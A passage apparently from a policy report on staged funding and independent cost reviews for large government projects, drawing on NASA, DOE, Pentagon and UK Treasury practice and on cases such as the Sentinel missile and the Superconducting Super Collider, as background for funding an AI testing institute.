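At NASA, outside scrutiny comes mainly from a standing review board of experts who do not work on the project. The board examines the project's estimate and confidence calculation, and may obtain its own estimate. NASA therefore relies more than the Pentagon does on reviewing the project's figures.

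A law also requires NASA to report to Congress if a project's development cost grows by more than 15 per cent. If the cost grows by more than 30 per cent, NASA must stop spending on the project after 18 months unless Congress votes to continue it. On paper this is stricter than Nunn–McCurdy, because the head of the agency can't keep the project going by certifying it.

The rules NASA (2021) issued had a printed expiry date of 3 August 2026, but that probably doesn't mean the system has lapsed. The previous version, from NASA (2012), ran for more than eight years, and NASA's *Policy Documents, Decision Memos, and Corrective Action Plans* continued to list the same rulebook as governing space flight projects.

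### Britain's three business cases

British departments can approve smaller projects themselves. HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026) requires Treasury approval when a project's whole-life cost reaches the department's delegated limit, or when a proposal is novel or contentious. Spending without the required approval is officially irregular, which is a serious matter for the senior official who answers to Parliament for it.

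A project normally needs approval at three stages. The Strategic Outline Case explains why the government should act and sets out the main options. The Outline Business Case selects one option after detailed analysis. The Full Business Case follows the procurement process and sets out the final commercial and financial arrangements. Programmes made up of several projects need approval for each tranche. This approach is closer to a gated budget than anything in AISI's current plan.

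The largest projects, mostly those above £1 billion, can join the Government Major Projects Portfolio. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which is part of the Treasury, then arranges an independent gate review before each business case. After a project has opened, NISTA's *Gate 5 Review* checks whether the promised benefits are arriving, and it can be repeated for as long as the service runs. Repeated reviews would suit a testing institute, whose work is ongoing, better than a review process that ends when a building opens.

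A "Red" rating means a project isn't ready to proceed. Reviewers then check whether the team has a good enough plan to fix the problems. If the rating is Red again, senior officials meet to agree a recovery plan, with funding that expires on a set date. The Treasury can also withhold funding, defer approval or cancel the project.

The British rules do not require a separate independent cost estimate at any of the three approvals. Reviewers may question the figures, but they must assess the whole project quickly. A full review for the most senior panels takes 5 to 15 days, which is enough time to find a missing item in a cost estimate but probably not to produce a new estimate for a billion-pound project.

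AISI would probably not face the NISTA reviews, because its £240 million plan and the extra £120 million total £360 million, well below the £1 billion threshold. However, the Treasury can make exceptions for projects of particular strategic importance.

### Who pays the estimators, and who has to listen

In all four systems, the people who check the costs work for the government or under contract to it. DOE and the Pentagon have their own cost offices, so the department that wants the project presumably also pays for the independent estimate. NASA likewise pays for its review boards. For its regular peer reviews, DOE requires the sites that lend the experts to cover the experts' costs from overhead accounts, so a project can't refuse a review because it has no budget for one. The Treasury's guidance has no rule on who pays NISTA's reviewers.

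Independence therefore depends mostly on who the estimators report to. Under DOE's rule, a project owner should never be the only cost estimator, and the second estimator should come from outside the line manager's chain of command. DOE was slow to accept this, and in 2010 GAO criticised a draft DOE policy that would have required independent estimates at project milestones only when senior managers asked for them.

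An estimator who is independent of the project may still work for the same department, whose leaders may be keen to build the project. A legislature could fund the estimators separately, but they would find it harder to get data and cooperation from the department's staff.

None of the four systems forces the decision-maker to adopt the outsiders' figure. The Pentagon's 1996 rules, quoted by the National Academies, said that senior officials "shall consider" independent assessments when making decisions. At DOE, an advisory board reviews the largest projects and votes on its recommendations, but the Deputy Secretary, who chairs the board, makes the final decision.

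There is a reasonable case for this, since estimators can be wrong and don't have to answer for the consequences of cancelling a project. An elected government may also decide that a facility is worth building at the higher price. The danger is that officials can approve the lower figure without saying why. The NASA rule on written reasons is a good compromise because it leaves the decision with the person responsible but creates a document that auditors can examine later. Britain goes further in one respect by requiring departments to publish a business case within four months of the Treasury approving a major project.

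The strictest limit on a decision-maker is also British. A project rated Red can't go to the Treasury's most senior panels until its rating improves. But the rating covers the whole project, so a project with a weak cost estimate might avoid a Red if everything else looked sound.

### Withholding money until a report arrives

A legislature can create its own gate by approving a sum and forbidding the agency to spend part of it until a condition is met. The condition is usually the delivery of a report, as in the Senate committee's proposal to withhold a quarter of the money for veterans' health records.

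Suppose Congress gives a testing centre $40 million for one fiscal year and allows it to commit only 75 per cent, or $30 million, until it delivers an independent cost estimate. If the estimate arrives in March, the centre has about six months to commit the other $10 million. If it arrives after the year ends on 30 September, the $10 million expires. Losing the money would harm the programme's work, but it may not affect the officials who delivered the estimate late.

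Lawmakers can also attach a condition to a particular purchase. In 2025 the House Armed Services Committee's *Ready, Capable, Lethal Fighting Forces* described a limit on money for accepting more KC-46 aerial refueling aircraft until the Pentagon submitted a plan to correct all their major deficiencies. This is stronger than asking for a general progress report because the money is for the aircraft that need fixing. But the Pentagon would get the money once it submitted the plan, before anyone had repaired an aircraft.

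These conditions mainly serve to get information. Congress can ask for more by requiring GAO to review a spending plan before the money becomes available, as it did for the modernisation of the tax agency's computers. It can't let a committee decide whether the report is good enough, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't give parts of itself a veto over the executive. Making a further release depend on the report's contents would require a new law or criteria in the original one.

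### What staging is worth

The hypothetical £100 million facility can illustrate the benefit of a gate. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of success and would be worth £250 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the government funds it all at once, the average result is a loss of £25 million (0.3 × £250 million − £100 million).

Now suppose the government spends £10 million on a prototype that reveals with certainty whether the facility will work. It spends the other £90 million only after a pass, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The average result is:

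*−10 + 0.3 × (250 − 90) = a gain of £38 million*

The project is now worth starting, although its chance of success hasn't changed. The entire £63 million improvement is what the funder saves on average by not spending £90 million in the 70 per cent of cases where the facility would have failed.

Real gates make mistakes. If 40 per cent of bad projects also pass, the share of projects that continue rises from 30 to 58 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). The average result is then −10 + 75 − 0.58 × 90, or a gain of £12.8 million. If every project passes, the gate changes nothing and the loss of £25 million returns. In general, compared with funding everything at once:

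*improvement = money held back × chance that the project is bad × chance that the gate stops a bad project*

In this example, the project breaks even when about 60 per cent of bad projects pass. If more than that pass, the government would do better not to start.

Holding back more money can be better than having a more accurate test. If the gate came after £50 million instead of £10 million, even a perfect test would produce a gain of only £10 million, less than the £12.8 million from the early test that lets 40 per cent of bad projects through. Government reviewers who wait for a complete design may therefore judge a project more accurately but save less money.

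The example favours staging in several ways. It assumes that the prototype is part of the work. If it were an extra cost, the perfect test would gain £35 million instead of £38 million, and a gate that passed everything would lose £35 million. The example also assumes that good projects always pass. If the gate wrongly stopped a fifth of them, the gain would fall by £9.6 million, from £12.8 million to £3.2 million. If closing a failed project cost £5 million, the gain would fall by another £2.1 million on average.

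### What delay costs

While a project waits at a gate, the government must still pay its team, and the benefits arrive later. If the team costs £1 million a month and the decision takes three months, the government spends £3 million whether the project passes or fails. That cost alone would cancel nearly a quarter of the gain from the imperfect gate.

A delay in benefits may matter little for a building that will last for decades. If a year's delay reduces the value of success by 10 per cent, from £250 million to £225 million, the average gain falls by £7.5 million. It is then £30.5 million with a perfect test and £5.3 million when 40 per cent of bad projects pass.

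AI testing may be different, because tests go out of date as models improve. The next table assumes that the facility's value halves with each year of delay. The rate is invented, but it is slower than the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, which doubles in less than five months by AISI's figures. The results are average gains or losses in millions of pounds and exclude the cost of keeping the team waiting.

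| Share of bad projects that pass | No delay | Three months' delay | One year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +38.0 | +26.1 | +0.5 |
| 40 per cent | +12.8 | +0.9 | −24.7 |
| All | −25.0 | −36.9 | −62.5 |

With these numbers, an imperfect gate that takes three months is barely worth having, and a year's delay cancels almost all the benefit of a perfect gate. Deciding quickly would add about as much value as using a substantially better test.

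Official approvals can be slow enough to hold up work. HM Treasury aims to respond to a business case within 28 days, but the most closely reviewed projects usually have their independent review six to eight weeks before the panel meets and must submit their papers at least three weeks before it. If the three approvals each held up work for two months, they would add half a year. A department can shorten this by preparing the next stage while reviewers examine the last one, and the Treasury allows some steps to run in parallel in urgent cases.

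The government could also commit a little money early, as DOE does when it orders equipment with long delivery times. Suppose it could avoid the three-month delay by ordering £15 million of equipment before the decision, and that the equipment would be worthless if the project stopped. Avoiding the delay is worth £11.9 million on average. With a perfect test, the project stops 70 per cent of the time, so the early order wastes £10.5 million on average and is only just worthwhile. With the imperfect test, the project stops 42 per cent of the time and the average waste is £6.3 million. The early order looks better with the imperfect test because that test is less likely to stop the project.

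## Do gates and independent cost reviews control spending?

In the example of the £100 million facility, the value of a gate depended on an invented figure for how often it stopped a bad project. The best real evidence comes from the Pentagon, which has put its largest programmes through milestones for decades and reports their costs to Congress. Outside reviews there could show officials earlier what a programme will cost, make it cheaper, or lead to its end. There is good evidence that they improve information but little that they lower costs, and the programmes that ended most recently had already been in development for five to 13 years.

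### Changes in the rules and changes in cost

The most direct study is *Are Changes in Acquisition Policy and Process and in Funding Climate Associated with Cost Growth?*, by David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. McNicol examined whether changes in the Pentagon's oversight rules had affected growth in the unit cost of 151 major programmes that had passed Milestone B or its predecessor. According to extracts in Breaking Defense, a trade publication, he found no statistically significant link between the rules in force and cost growth, but growth was "substantially higher" when defence money was tight than when it was plentiful.

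Most studies of overruns compare programmes by their characteristics, such as how mature their technology was. McNicol's approach, explained in a 2019 paper, instead classifies them by the funding climate and the major changes in acquisition policy. This suits the question of whether gates and reviews control spending, because large programmes that started in the same period faced broadly the same rules, and officials could not reserve the stricter rules for programmes that already looked troubled.

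Several things could explain why tight budgets go with cost growth. When money is short, a military service has more reason to submit an optimistic estimate, since a realistic one might lose the programme its place in the budget. Tight budgets can also raise costs directly. Air Force leaders recently added a year to production of the Long Range Standoff weapon, a nuclear cruise missile, because of near-term budget limits. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), this raised the programme's cost by $347 million, which no cost review could have prevented. Some measured growth isn't waste. If a service adds capabilities when money becomes available, the unit cost rises but the taxpayer gets a more capable weapon.

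McNicol's result doesn't show that gates are useless, because all 151 programmes had passed one. The study compares different versions of oversight and can't show what would happen without any. It also leaves out programmes that the gate stopped. A real effect could also be hard to detect. Suppose each set of rules covered about 30 programmes and cost growth varied between programmes with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Average growth under two sets of rules would then have to differ by about 25 points to be statistically significant. A reform that cut average growth by 10 points would save billions of dollars and could easily go unnoticed.

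GAO was more positive in 2020. It found that programmes begun since 2010 had stayed closer to their budget estimates than earlier ones. The newer programmes began after a reform law that also set up the Pentagon's present cost office. But none of them was more than about ten years old, and GAO observed that most cost growth comes after production starts. The 43 current programmes that have delivered an initial capability took 11 years on average to do so. Unless the older programmes were measured at the same age, the comparison favours the younger ones.

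CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, reported that the average time and cost of fielding major weapons had grown significantly over the previous 15 years. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because a programme can stay close to its estimate if the estimate is high enough.

The same problem makes it hard to judge NASA's 70 per cent confidence rule, which dates from 2009. Suppose a spacecraft has an even chance of costing less than $500 million and a 70 per cent chance of costing less than $580 million. If it costs $550 million, it is 10 per cent over a budget set at even odds and 5 per cent under one set by NASA's rule, but the taxpayer pays the same. Fewer overruns would show that NASA gives Congress more honest figures, which is useful, but not that its spacecraft are cheaper.

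Outsiders can in principle check NASA's rule, under which about 70 of every 100 projects should meet both their cost and schedule targets. But checking takes a long time, because even if NASA's estimates were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 23 per cent chance that 12 or fewer of the first 20 projects met both targets. GAO has kept NASA's management of its large purchases on its list of high-risk government activities since 1990, so it evidently doesn't think the rule has solved the problem.

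### Why reviewed programmes can look worse

Comparing programmes that had an independent review with those that did not would be misleading, because the four official systems send their largest and most difficult projects to the strictest reviews. In the invented example below, review cuts cost growth by a fifth for every reviewed project, from 10 to 8 per cent for simple projects and from 60 to 48 per cent for risky ones. Officials review 90 of the 100 risky projects but only 10 of the 100 simple ones.

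| | Simple projects | Risky projects | Average cost growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 10 projects, 8 per cent growth | 90 projects, 48 per cent growth | 44 per cent |
| Not reviewed | 90 projects, 10 per cent growth | 10 projects, 60 per cent growth | 15 per cent |

The reviewed projects overrun almost three times as much as the unreviewed ones, even though review helped every one of them. The last column alone would therefore give the false impression that reviews do harm.

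A bias in the other direction is also possible. If a gate stops the worst projects, they disappear from the data, and the surviving projects look well managed even if the reviews did nothing for them. Anyone who doesn't separate a gate's effect on costs from its effect on cancellations may therefore credit it with controlling the surviving projects' costs when it only cancelled the worst projects.

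Changes in review thresholds offer a fairer test. The US Department of Energy, for example, raised its threshold at Critical Decision 1 from $100 million to $300 million. Researchers could compare projects between those two sizes before and after the change, using slightly larger projects, which still need the review, to account for other things that changed at the same time. Few projects will fall in that range, and the results will take years. Project managers can also bias the comparison by keeping their estimates just under the threshold.

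### Warnings that changed a budget, and one that didn't

The clearest benefit of an independent estimate is that it can change the amount budgeted. For the Long Range Standoff weapon, the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense disagreed by $1.9 billion about the cost of production. That is about 12 per cent of the missile's total cost, if the total is inferred from the share that GAO reports for software. According to GAO, the programme's officials now accept the Office of the Secretary of Defense's higher estimate as the right basis for their fiscal 2027 request.

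Nobody will know whether the higher figure is accurate until the Air Force has bought the missiles, and the two offices were still working on an updated estimate in 2026. However, Congress is now considering a request based on the higher figure. This doesn't lower the missile's cost, but it makes the Air Force less likely to commit to production and then discover that it needs another $1.9 billion.

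A good review had almost no effect on the Army's plans for its new assault helicopter, the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft. A design review and schedule analysis in March 2024 rated the programme at high risk of missing its dates and found that production could start up to 18 months late. Army leaders then decided to start production 18 months earlier than planned and to bring forward the first prototype by at least three months. The earlier prototype date has also made it harder to reduce the aircraft's weight, which already threatens some planned missions.

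The Army may have judged that it needed the helicopter urgently enough to accept the risk, and elected governments and their officials are entitled to make such choices. The review at least lets anyone see what they chose to disregard.

Costs appear to have kept rising despite better information. In GAO's latest totals, 46 of the 72 major programmes with usable data reported increases in the past year, totalling $122 billion, and 16 reported decreases, totalling $47 billion. But these totals are a poor measure of how well the Pentagon controls costs because they include changes in how many weapons it plans to buy. Among the 32 programmes GAO examined most closely, one of the largest increases came from a decision to buy more aircraft carriers, and the largest decrease came from a new way of calculating inflation.

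### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that will replace the Minuteman III, which the US has deployed in silos since 1970. The Air Force chose to build a new missile after a 2014 study, arguing partly that it would cost less over its lifetime than extending the life of the old one. It planned to buy 659 missiles, including 25 for development and testing, and to modernise more than 600 facilities across the Great Plains, including 450 silos.

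The Sentinel missile programme passed Milestone B in September 2020 with an expected cost of $77.7 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). Such a decision normally includes an independent estimate from the Pentagon's cost office. If this one did, the estimate missed the problem.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that in January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost of each Sentinel missile, including its share of development and construction, had risen by at least 37 per cent. A rise of 25 per cent counts as a critical breach of the Nunn–McCurdy law. The Pentagon reviewed the programme for almost six months and in July put the cost of a "reasonably modified" version at $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate.

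| Date | Total cost | Cost per missile | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $77.7 billion | $118 million | Estimate at Milestone B |
| January 2024 | About $107 billion | $162 million | Air Force's notice to Congress |
| July 2024 | $140.9 billion | About $214 million | Pentagon's cost office |
| Early December 2026 | No new figure announced | No new figure announced | Estimate due for the new Milestone B |

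The $107 billion and $214 million figures come from multiplying or dividing by 659 missiles, which assumes that all the figures use the same prices and quantities. On that basis, the review's estimate was about $34 billion higher than the Air Force's notice implied. The review also found that most of the increase came from the launch centres, the silos and the work of converting them, and less from the missile itself. This is strong evidence that an independent review can improve information, although it came more than three years after the gate where it would have been most useful.

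The review may also have reduced the cost. Military Times reported that Sentinel had been heading for about $160 billion before the Pentagon ordered changes, so the modified version would save about $19 billion, or 12 per cent. But that saving is the difference between two estimates, and the July 2024 figure may not fully reflect the Air Force's later decision not to reuse old silos.

The review did not stop the programme. By law the Pentagon had to end Sentinel unless it certified that the programme met all five conditions for continuing, and William LaPlante, the head of weapons buying, certified that it did. LaPlante was also the official who decided on the programme's milestones. He hadn't held the job in 2020, so he was not defending his own earlier decision, but he both led the review and decided its outcome.

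The conditions left him little room. One concerns whether a cheaper alternative could meet the military's requirements, and since its defence act for fiscal 2017, Congress has required the Air Force to keep at least 400 of these missiles on alert. The main alternative was to keep the Minuteman III for longer, but in January 2024 Air Force officials said they saw no "viable" way to do this in the long term. In September 2025, GAO found that the Air Force might operate the old missile until 2050, despite problems getting parts. The delays to Sentinel may therefore force the Air Force to adopt much of the option it had rejected.

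LaPlante withdrew Sentinel's Milestone B approval, which sent the programme back to the gate, and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. This was the strongest action the review produced. GAO (2026) saw the restructuring as an opportunity to produce a proper overall schedule and correct other faults behind the breach. But funding continued, and the Pentagon requested $4.6 billion for fiscal 2027, when Sentinel had no approved baseline against which to measure the spending.

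The current state of the programme is mixed:

- **Technology:** By January 2026 only four of the 15 critical technologies were mature, and the contractor had written about 18 per cent of the software.
- **Silos:** In October the Air Force announced a new environmental review because it now plans to build new silos instead of converting old ones. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* reports that the Air Force expects the final version in spring 2028.
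- **Cost:** General Dale White, who runs the programme, told senators in April that the new estimate would be ready in the summer. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that it was not.
- **Approval:** White has a better opinion of the design for the ground facilities, which he said had "really turned the corner". Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reported that the new Milestone B decision might come in December.

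The Air Force now expects the first Sentinel missiles to be ready in the early 2030s instead of 2029. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, said on 2 December that the Air Force had approved the start of flight tests in 2027, according to *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* by the Russian news agency Interfax. The report does not mention a Milestone B decision.

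If the Air Force keeps to this timetable, it will set the new baseline more than a year before it finishes the environmental review of the new silos. That would repeat part of the mistake of 2020, when officials approved a cost for the ground facilities before they understood the work. A defender of the timetable could reply that waiting until 2028 would leave the programme without a baseline for almost four years, which might be worse.

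### Programmes that did end

According to GAO's latest assessment, three other Pentagon programmes were ending or might end. The Army terminated the M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut the Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, and the Pentagon was still considering the recommendation in March 2026.

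GAO attributes all three decisions to development problems and long delays, and none of them to a scheduled milestone or an independent cost estimate. It had reported some of the problems earlier. In May 2024, 18 months before the Navy cut the order, it warned that the frigate's unstable design had stalled construction. In 2019, more than six years before the recommendation to cancel OCX, it found that the program's team was leaving users' complaints unresolved.

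Stopping a program late saves only the money not yet spent, and stopping has its own costs. The Army expects to pay about $65 million to end the M-10 contracts, and the Navy plans to spend $2 billion to find other work for the frigate's shipyard and train its workers.

British gate reviews have a similarly uneven record. In July 2023 the government's project watchdog, now part of NISTA, rated the first two phases of the HS2 high-speed railway Red, meaning that successful delivery appeared unachievable. That October the Prime Minister cancelled the second phase and the rest of the northern route but continued the first. The rating cannot explain why only one of the two phases was cancelled, since both received it. The most obvious difference is that major construction was already under way on the first phase.

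### What review costs

Official accounts rarely separate the cost of a review from the cost of running the programme, but it can be roughly estimated. If six reviewers each spend ten days on a project, and its own staff spend three times as many days in total preparing documents and answering questions, the review takes 240 working days, or a little more than a year for one person. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per post, that would cost about $380,000. This is trivial compared with the $4.6 billion requested for Sentinel, but almost 4 per cent of CAISI's annual $10 million.

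The more serious burden may be the time that reviews take from people who are already busy. Most of the weapons programmes in GAO's assessment reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing the acquisition staff who left. A small testing institute would have the same difficulty, because the staff who can explain its costs to reviewers often run its tests too.

Review also takes time. Sentinel will have spent about 29 months without a baseline if the decision comes in December 2026. The Air Force blames slow decisions for some of the programme's past trouble, and *Delivering deterrence* (U.S. Air Force, 2026), its statement on the restructured programme, presents White's new post as a way to "cut through bureaucracy". However, the review did not cause the whole delay, because the Air Force needed much of the time to redesign silos that would not have worked as planned.

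The Pentagon has also tried using fewer gates. Its "middle tier" route is meant to produce a prototype or usable weapon within five years and avoids most of the usual milestones. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route started with immature technologies, and GAO found that some were ending without producing anything the military could use. Gates might have exposed the technical problems, but this is only weak evidence for them, because the Pentagon may choose the faster route for its more experimental work, where failures are normal.

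Some programmes use the faster route to buy equipment before the decision to produce it. The Army moved an upgrade of its Chinook helicopter to this route in September 2025 and put off the production decision by about two years, to 2027. In the meantime it can buy up to 24 of the upgraded helicopters. It bought six in fiscal 2025 and planned to buy up to six more in fiscal 2026. The Army says it needs them for urgent priorities, but a decision against production in 2027 would come after it had bought some of the aircraft.

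GAO criticises traditional gates for a different reason, which is that the Pentagon measures programmes against requirements and costs fixed before design begins, so a programme can meet its baseline and still deliver an obsolete weapon. AI tests could become obsolete in the same way. Leading companies, which GAO recommends as models, also decide repeatedly whether to continue, but they ask whether the results so far justify more investment rather than whether the team has followed the original plan.

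Any gate gives the people who must pass it a reason to make the criteria easy. The Air Force has declared its KC-46 tanker initially capable, although Boeing has not delivered all the required equipment, which includes nine sets of wing refuelling pods. The programme office argues that accepting aircraft while Boeing fixes them is the fastest and cheapest way to get a fully working tanker. That may be true, but it means outsiders can learn less from the declaration than they might assume.

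The meaning of Sentinel's "first flight" has changed in a similar way. In 2025 the Air Force planned to make that flight from a silo in March 2028. It now plans to launch the first five missiles from an above-ground pad, starting in June 2027, and to make the first silo launch between April and June 2030. There are good reasons to test the missile before the silo is ready. But a list of milestones would now show the first flight nine months ahead of the 2025 plan, even though the first silo launch is more than two years behind it.

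## Do early stages commit a government to the whole programme?

The Sentinel missile programme lost its Milestone B approval but kept its funding. Sceptics of staged budgets would expect this, because they think the real commitment happens at the start. A small first tranche is easy to approve, and it pays for staff, contracts and buildings, which gives people an interest in the next tranche. Once the programme passes a gate, supporters can cite the pass as proof that it is well run. By the time anyone knows the full cost, stopping may be politically or legally very hard, and the government has in effect committed to the whole programme without a decision to do so.

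### How a small start can grow

Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that the first budget of a civic project is "really just a down payment". Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl had made a similar accusation in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners learned. The errors were mostly underestimates and had not shrunk in 70 years, so they concluded that promoters deliberately understated costs to win approval. Staged funding could make this easier, since a promoter who needs only the first tranche can leave the later ones vague.

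The people who approve the first tranche may also find it hard to refuse the second. *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes an experiment in which 240 business students played a company executive dividing research money between two divisions. Half of them chose a division to receive $10 million and then learned how it had performed. The others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Everyone then divided another $20 million. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed this to people wanting to prove that their original decision was right.

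Dustin Sleesman, Donald Conlon, Gerry McNamara and colleagues (2012) pooled decades of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. They found that people were more likely to persist with a failing project if they felt responsible for it, had already spent a lot on it or were close to finishing. Much of this research had students spend imaginary money. Bruce McCain's *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure* (1986) found that this tendency faded as participants saw more bad results. This suggests that honest reviews at each funding stage might eventually overcome a decision-maker's reluctance to stop, though only after more spending.

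Organisations can persist with a project for much longer than individuals. In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power station at Shoreham, New York, that would cost about $75 million. The company spent more than $5 billion on it, and it never operated commercially. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) traces the history. The plant looked profitable at first, and managers later had to defend what they had spent. Eventually the investment was so large that abandoning it could have bankrupted the company. The company got out under a settlement that let it recover much of its loss through higher electricity prices, while a state agency took over the plant for one dollar. Shoreham was a private project and an extreme case, so it doesn't tell us how often escalation happens, but it suggests that an organisation can stop more easily when someone else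 agrees to bear part of the loss.

A formal gate can also come after the real decision. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Chantal Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg, Bert van Wee and colleagues, 2010) examined two Dutch railways: a freight line from Rotterdam to Germany and a high-speed line towards Belgium. It found signs that officials had committed themselves to the lines before the formal decision to build, and had stopped seriously considering alternatives. A review at the formal decision point would then have checked the cost of a choice that officials were no longer willing to change.

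Passing a review may help the programme by reassuring legislators and newspapers, even if the review does not affect what happens next. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those procedures separate from the real work. Their paper was theoretical, so it explains why a government might hold ceremonial reviews but does not show that any particular review is one.

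### Why a sensible funder pays again

Even a funder with no pride at stake can end up paying for a bad project. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). In their model, good projects need one loan and poor ones need two. The borrower knows which kind it has, but the lender finds out only after making the first loan.

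Suppose a funder gives a team £50 million for a system that will be worth £80 million, but the project turns out to be a poor one and needs another £50 million. Nobody would have paid £100 million for the system at the start. But the first £50 million is already spent, so the funder loses £50 million if it stops and only £20 million if it continues, and it continues. Teams with poor projects can work this out in advance, so they apply. If the funder could make a believable promise never to pay twice, many of them would not apply.

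More generally, a funder would refuse a project at the start but finish it later whenever:

*remaining cost < value of the finished project < total cost*

A facility's total cost exceeds the cost of finishing it by the amount already spent. Suppose the total is £100 million. Once a government has spent £10 million, a facility worth between £90 million and £100 million is worth finishing even though it was not worth starting. Once it has spent £50 million, the same is true of any facility worth between £50 million and £100 million. A small first tranche therefore creates a purely financial reason to finish a facility that was not worth starting only in close cases. If small tranches often commit governments to large programmes, the cause must be psychological or political, or the cost estimates must keep rising.

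When cost estimates keep rising, a government can have good reason to approve each stage and still spend more than the project is worth. Suppose a facility is worth £100 million and its team expects to build it for £80 million. After spending £40 million, the team says it needs another £70 million. The government agrees, because £70 million is less than the finished facility is worth. After another £40 million, the team says it needs £60 million more, and the government agrees for the same reason. It ends up paying £140 million for something worth £100 million. Its mistake was to trust the £60 million estimate, because a team that has underestimated the remaining cost twice will probably do so again.

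In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, several small lenders can refuse to refinance a project more credibly than one large lender. A small lender that runs out of money has to bring in another, which knows less about the project, and this makes refinancing less attractive to both. A national treasury is like the large lender, since everyone knows it can find another £50 million. But in the model, lenders who cannot refinance slow projects also turn away good projects that need a long time, and safety research probably includes some of these.

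### Reasons to doubt the sceptics

Finishing an expensive project is often right. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon (2010) argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people can have good reasons to consider past spending. Past spending may provide information about the chance of success, and a reputation for finishing projects is valuable. A government that often abandons projects would probably have to pay its next suppliers more to cover the risk of cancellation.

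Some projects, like the £100 million facility in the earlier example, are worth starting only because the government can stop them. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman made the general argument in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). A government that refused to fund any first stage without a firm total cost would miss these projects. This seems a strong argument against such a rule for AI testing, where nobody knows the price of a good test suite until someone has tried to build one.

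*On De-bunking "Fake News" in a Post Truth Era* (2019), by Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, disputes Flyvbjerg's evidence of deception. Flyvbjerg's team measured overruns from the formal decision to build, but Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui object that projects often change a lot between that decision and construction. They argue that much of the overrun pays for a larger or different project, and that ordinary uncertainty explains much of the rest. Flyvbjerg's team can reply that the early estimate is the right baseline because officials relied on it when they chose the project.

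Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*, explained how cost overruns can arise even when planners are honest. Suppose two equally useful railways would each cost £100 million, but planners estimate one at £80 million and the other at £120 million. The government builds the first, which overruns by 25 per cent. Choosing the project with the lower estimate made an overrun more likely.

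Flyvbjerg's critics have weakened the case that planners lie, but the case that approved cost estimates are too low still stands. A government should want outsiders to check the estimates whether or not planners lie. Their motive matters more for other measures, such as penalties for bad estimates, which could deter lying but would punish honest planners for bad luck.

Governments also stop large programmes, as the Pentagon did with the M-10 Booker vehicle and Britain did with the northern part of HS2. These cancellations rule out the strongest version of the argument, that an early commitment is irreversible. They don't show how many programmes governments should have stopped but didn't.

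### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the world's most powerful particle accelerator, with an 87-kilometre underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. President Reagan approved it in January 1987 at an estimated cost of about $4.4 billion. By 1991 the Department of Energy had raised the estimate to $8.25 billion, partly because the earlier one left out inflation. The new budget included $1.7 billion from other countries, which had promised almost nothing. In early 1993 the new Clinton administration proposed slowing construction to reduce annual spending, and the expected total rose above $10 billion.

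Congress had funded the project year by year. The House of Representatives voted to end it in June 1992, but the Senate voted to keep it. In October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 against further construction, and this time the Senate gave way. The government had spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel. Congress provided $640 million that year to close the project down.

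The $2 billion already spent on the collider did not save it. Nearly all the scientific value depended on finishing the ring, so Congress faced more than $8 billion of further spending for a benefit that was hard to put in dollars. However, the first estimate was less than half the later one, and the project took six years to stop. A sceptic would argue from this that Congress would never have approved the collider at $10 billion.

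The collider also shows that an early stage can reduce a programme's support. About 25 states competed for the site, which gave each a reason to want the project funded, but most lost that reason when the department chose Texas in November 1988. *Tunnel Visions*, by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb (2015), describes several other causes of the loss of support, including management disputes, the missing foreign money and the end of the Cold War. More than 100 members of the House in 1993 were new, so they had no earlier vote for the collider to defend.

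In June 1993, the same House voted by a margin of one to keep funding Space Station Freedom, the predecessor of the International Space Station, the day before it voted heavily against the collider. NASA had already signed agreements with Europe, Japan and Canada. Two votes are too few to show that foreign partners made the difference, but legal promises to allies seem more likely to lock a government in than money already spent.

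Congress ended the collider through an annual vote rather than at a planned gate. It had not set a cost or a scientific result at which it would end the project, and members voted partly on the deficit and partly on management. The cancellation came late and left a tunnel that nobody needed.

### Edinburgh's exascale computer

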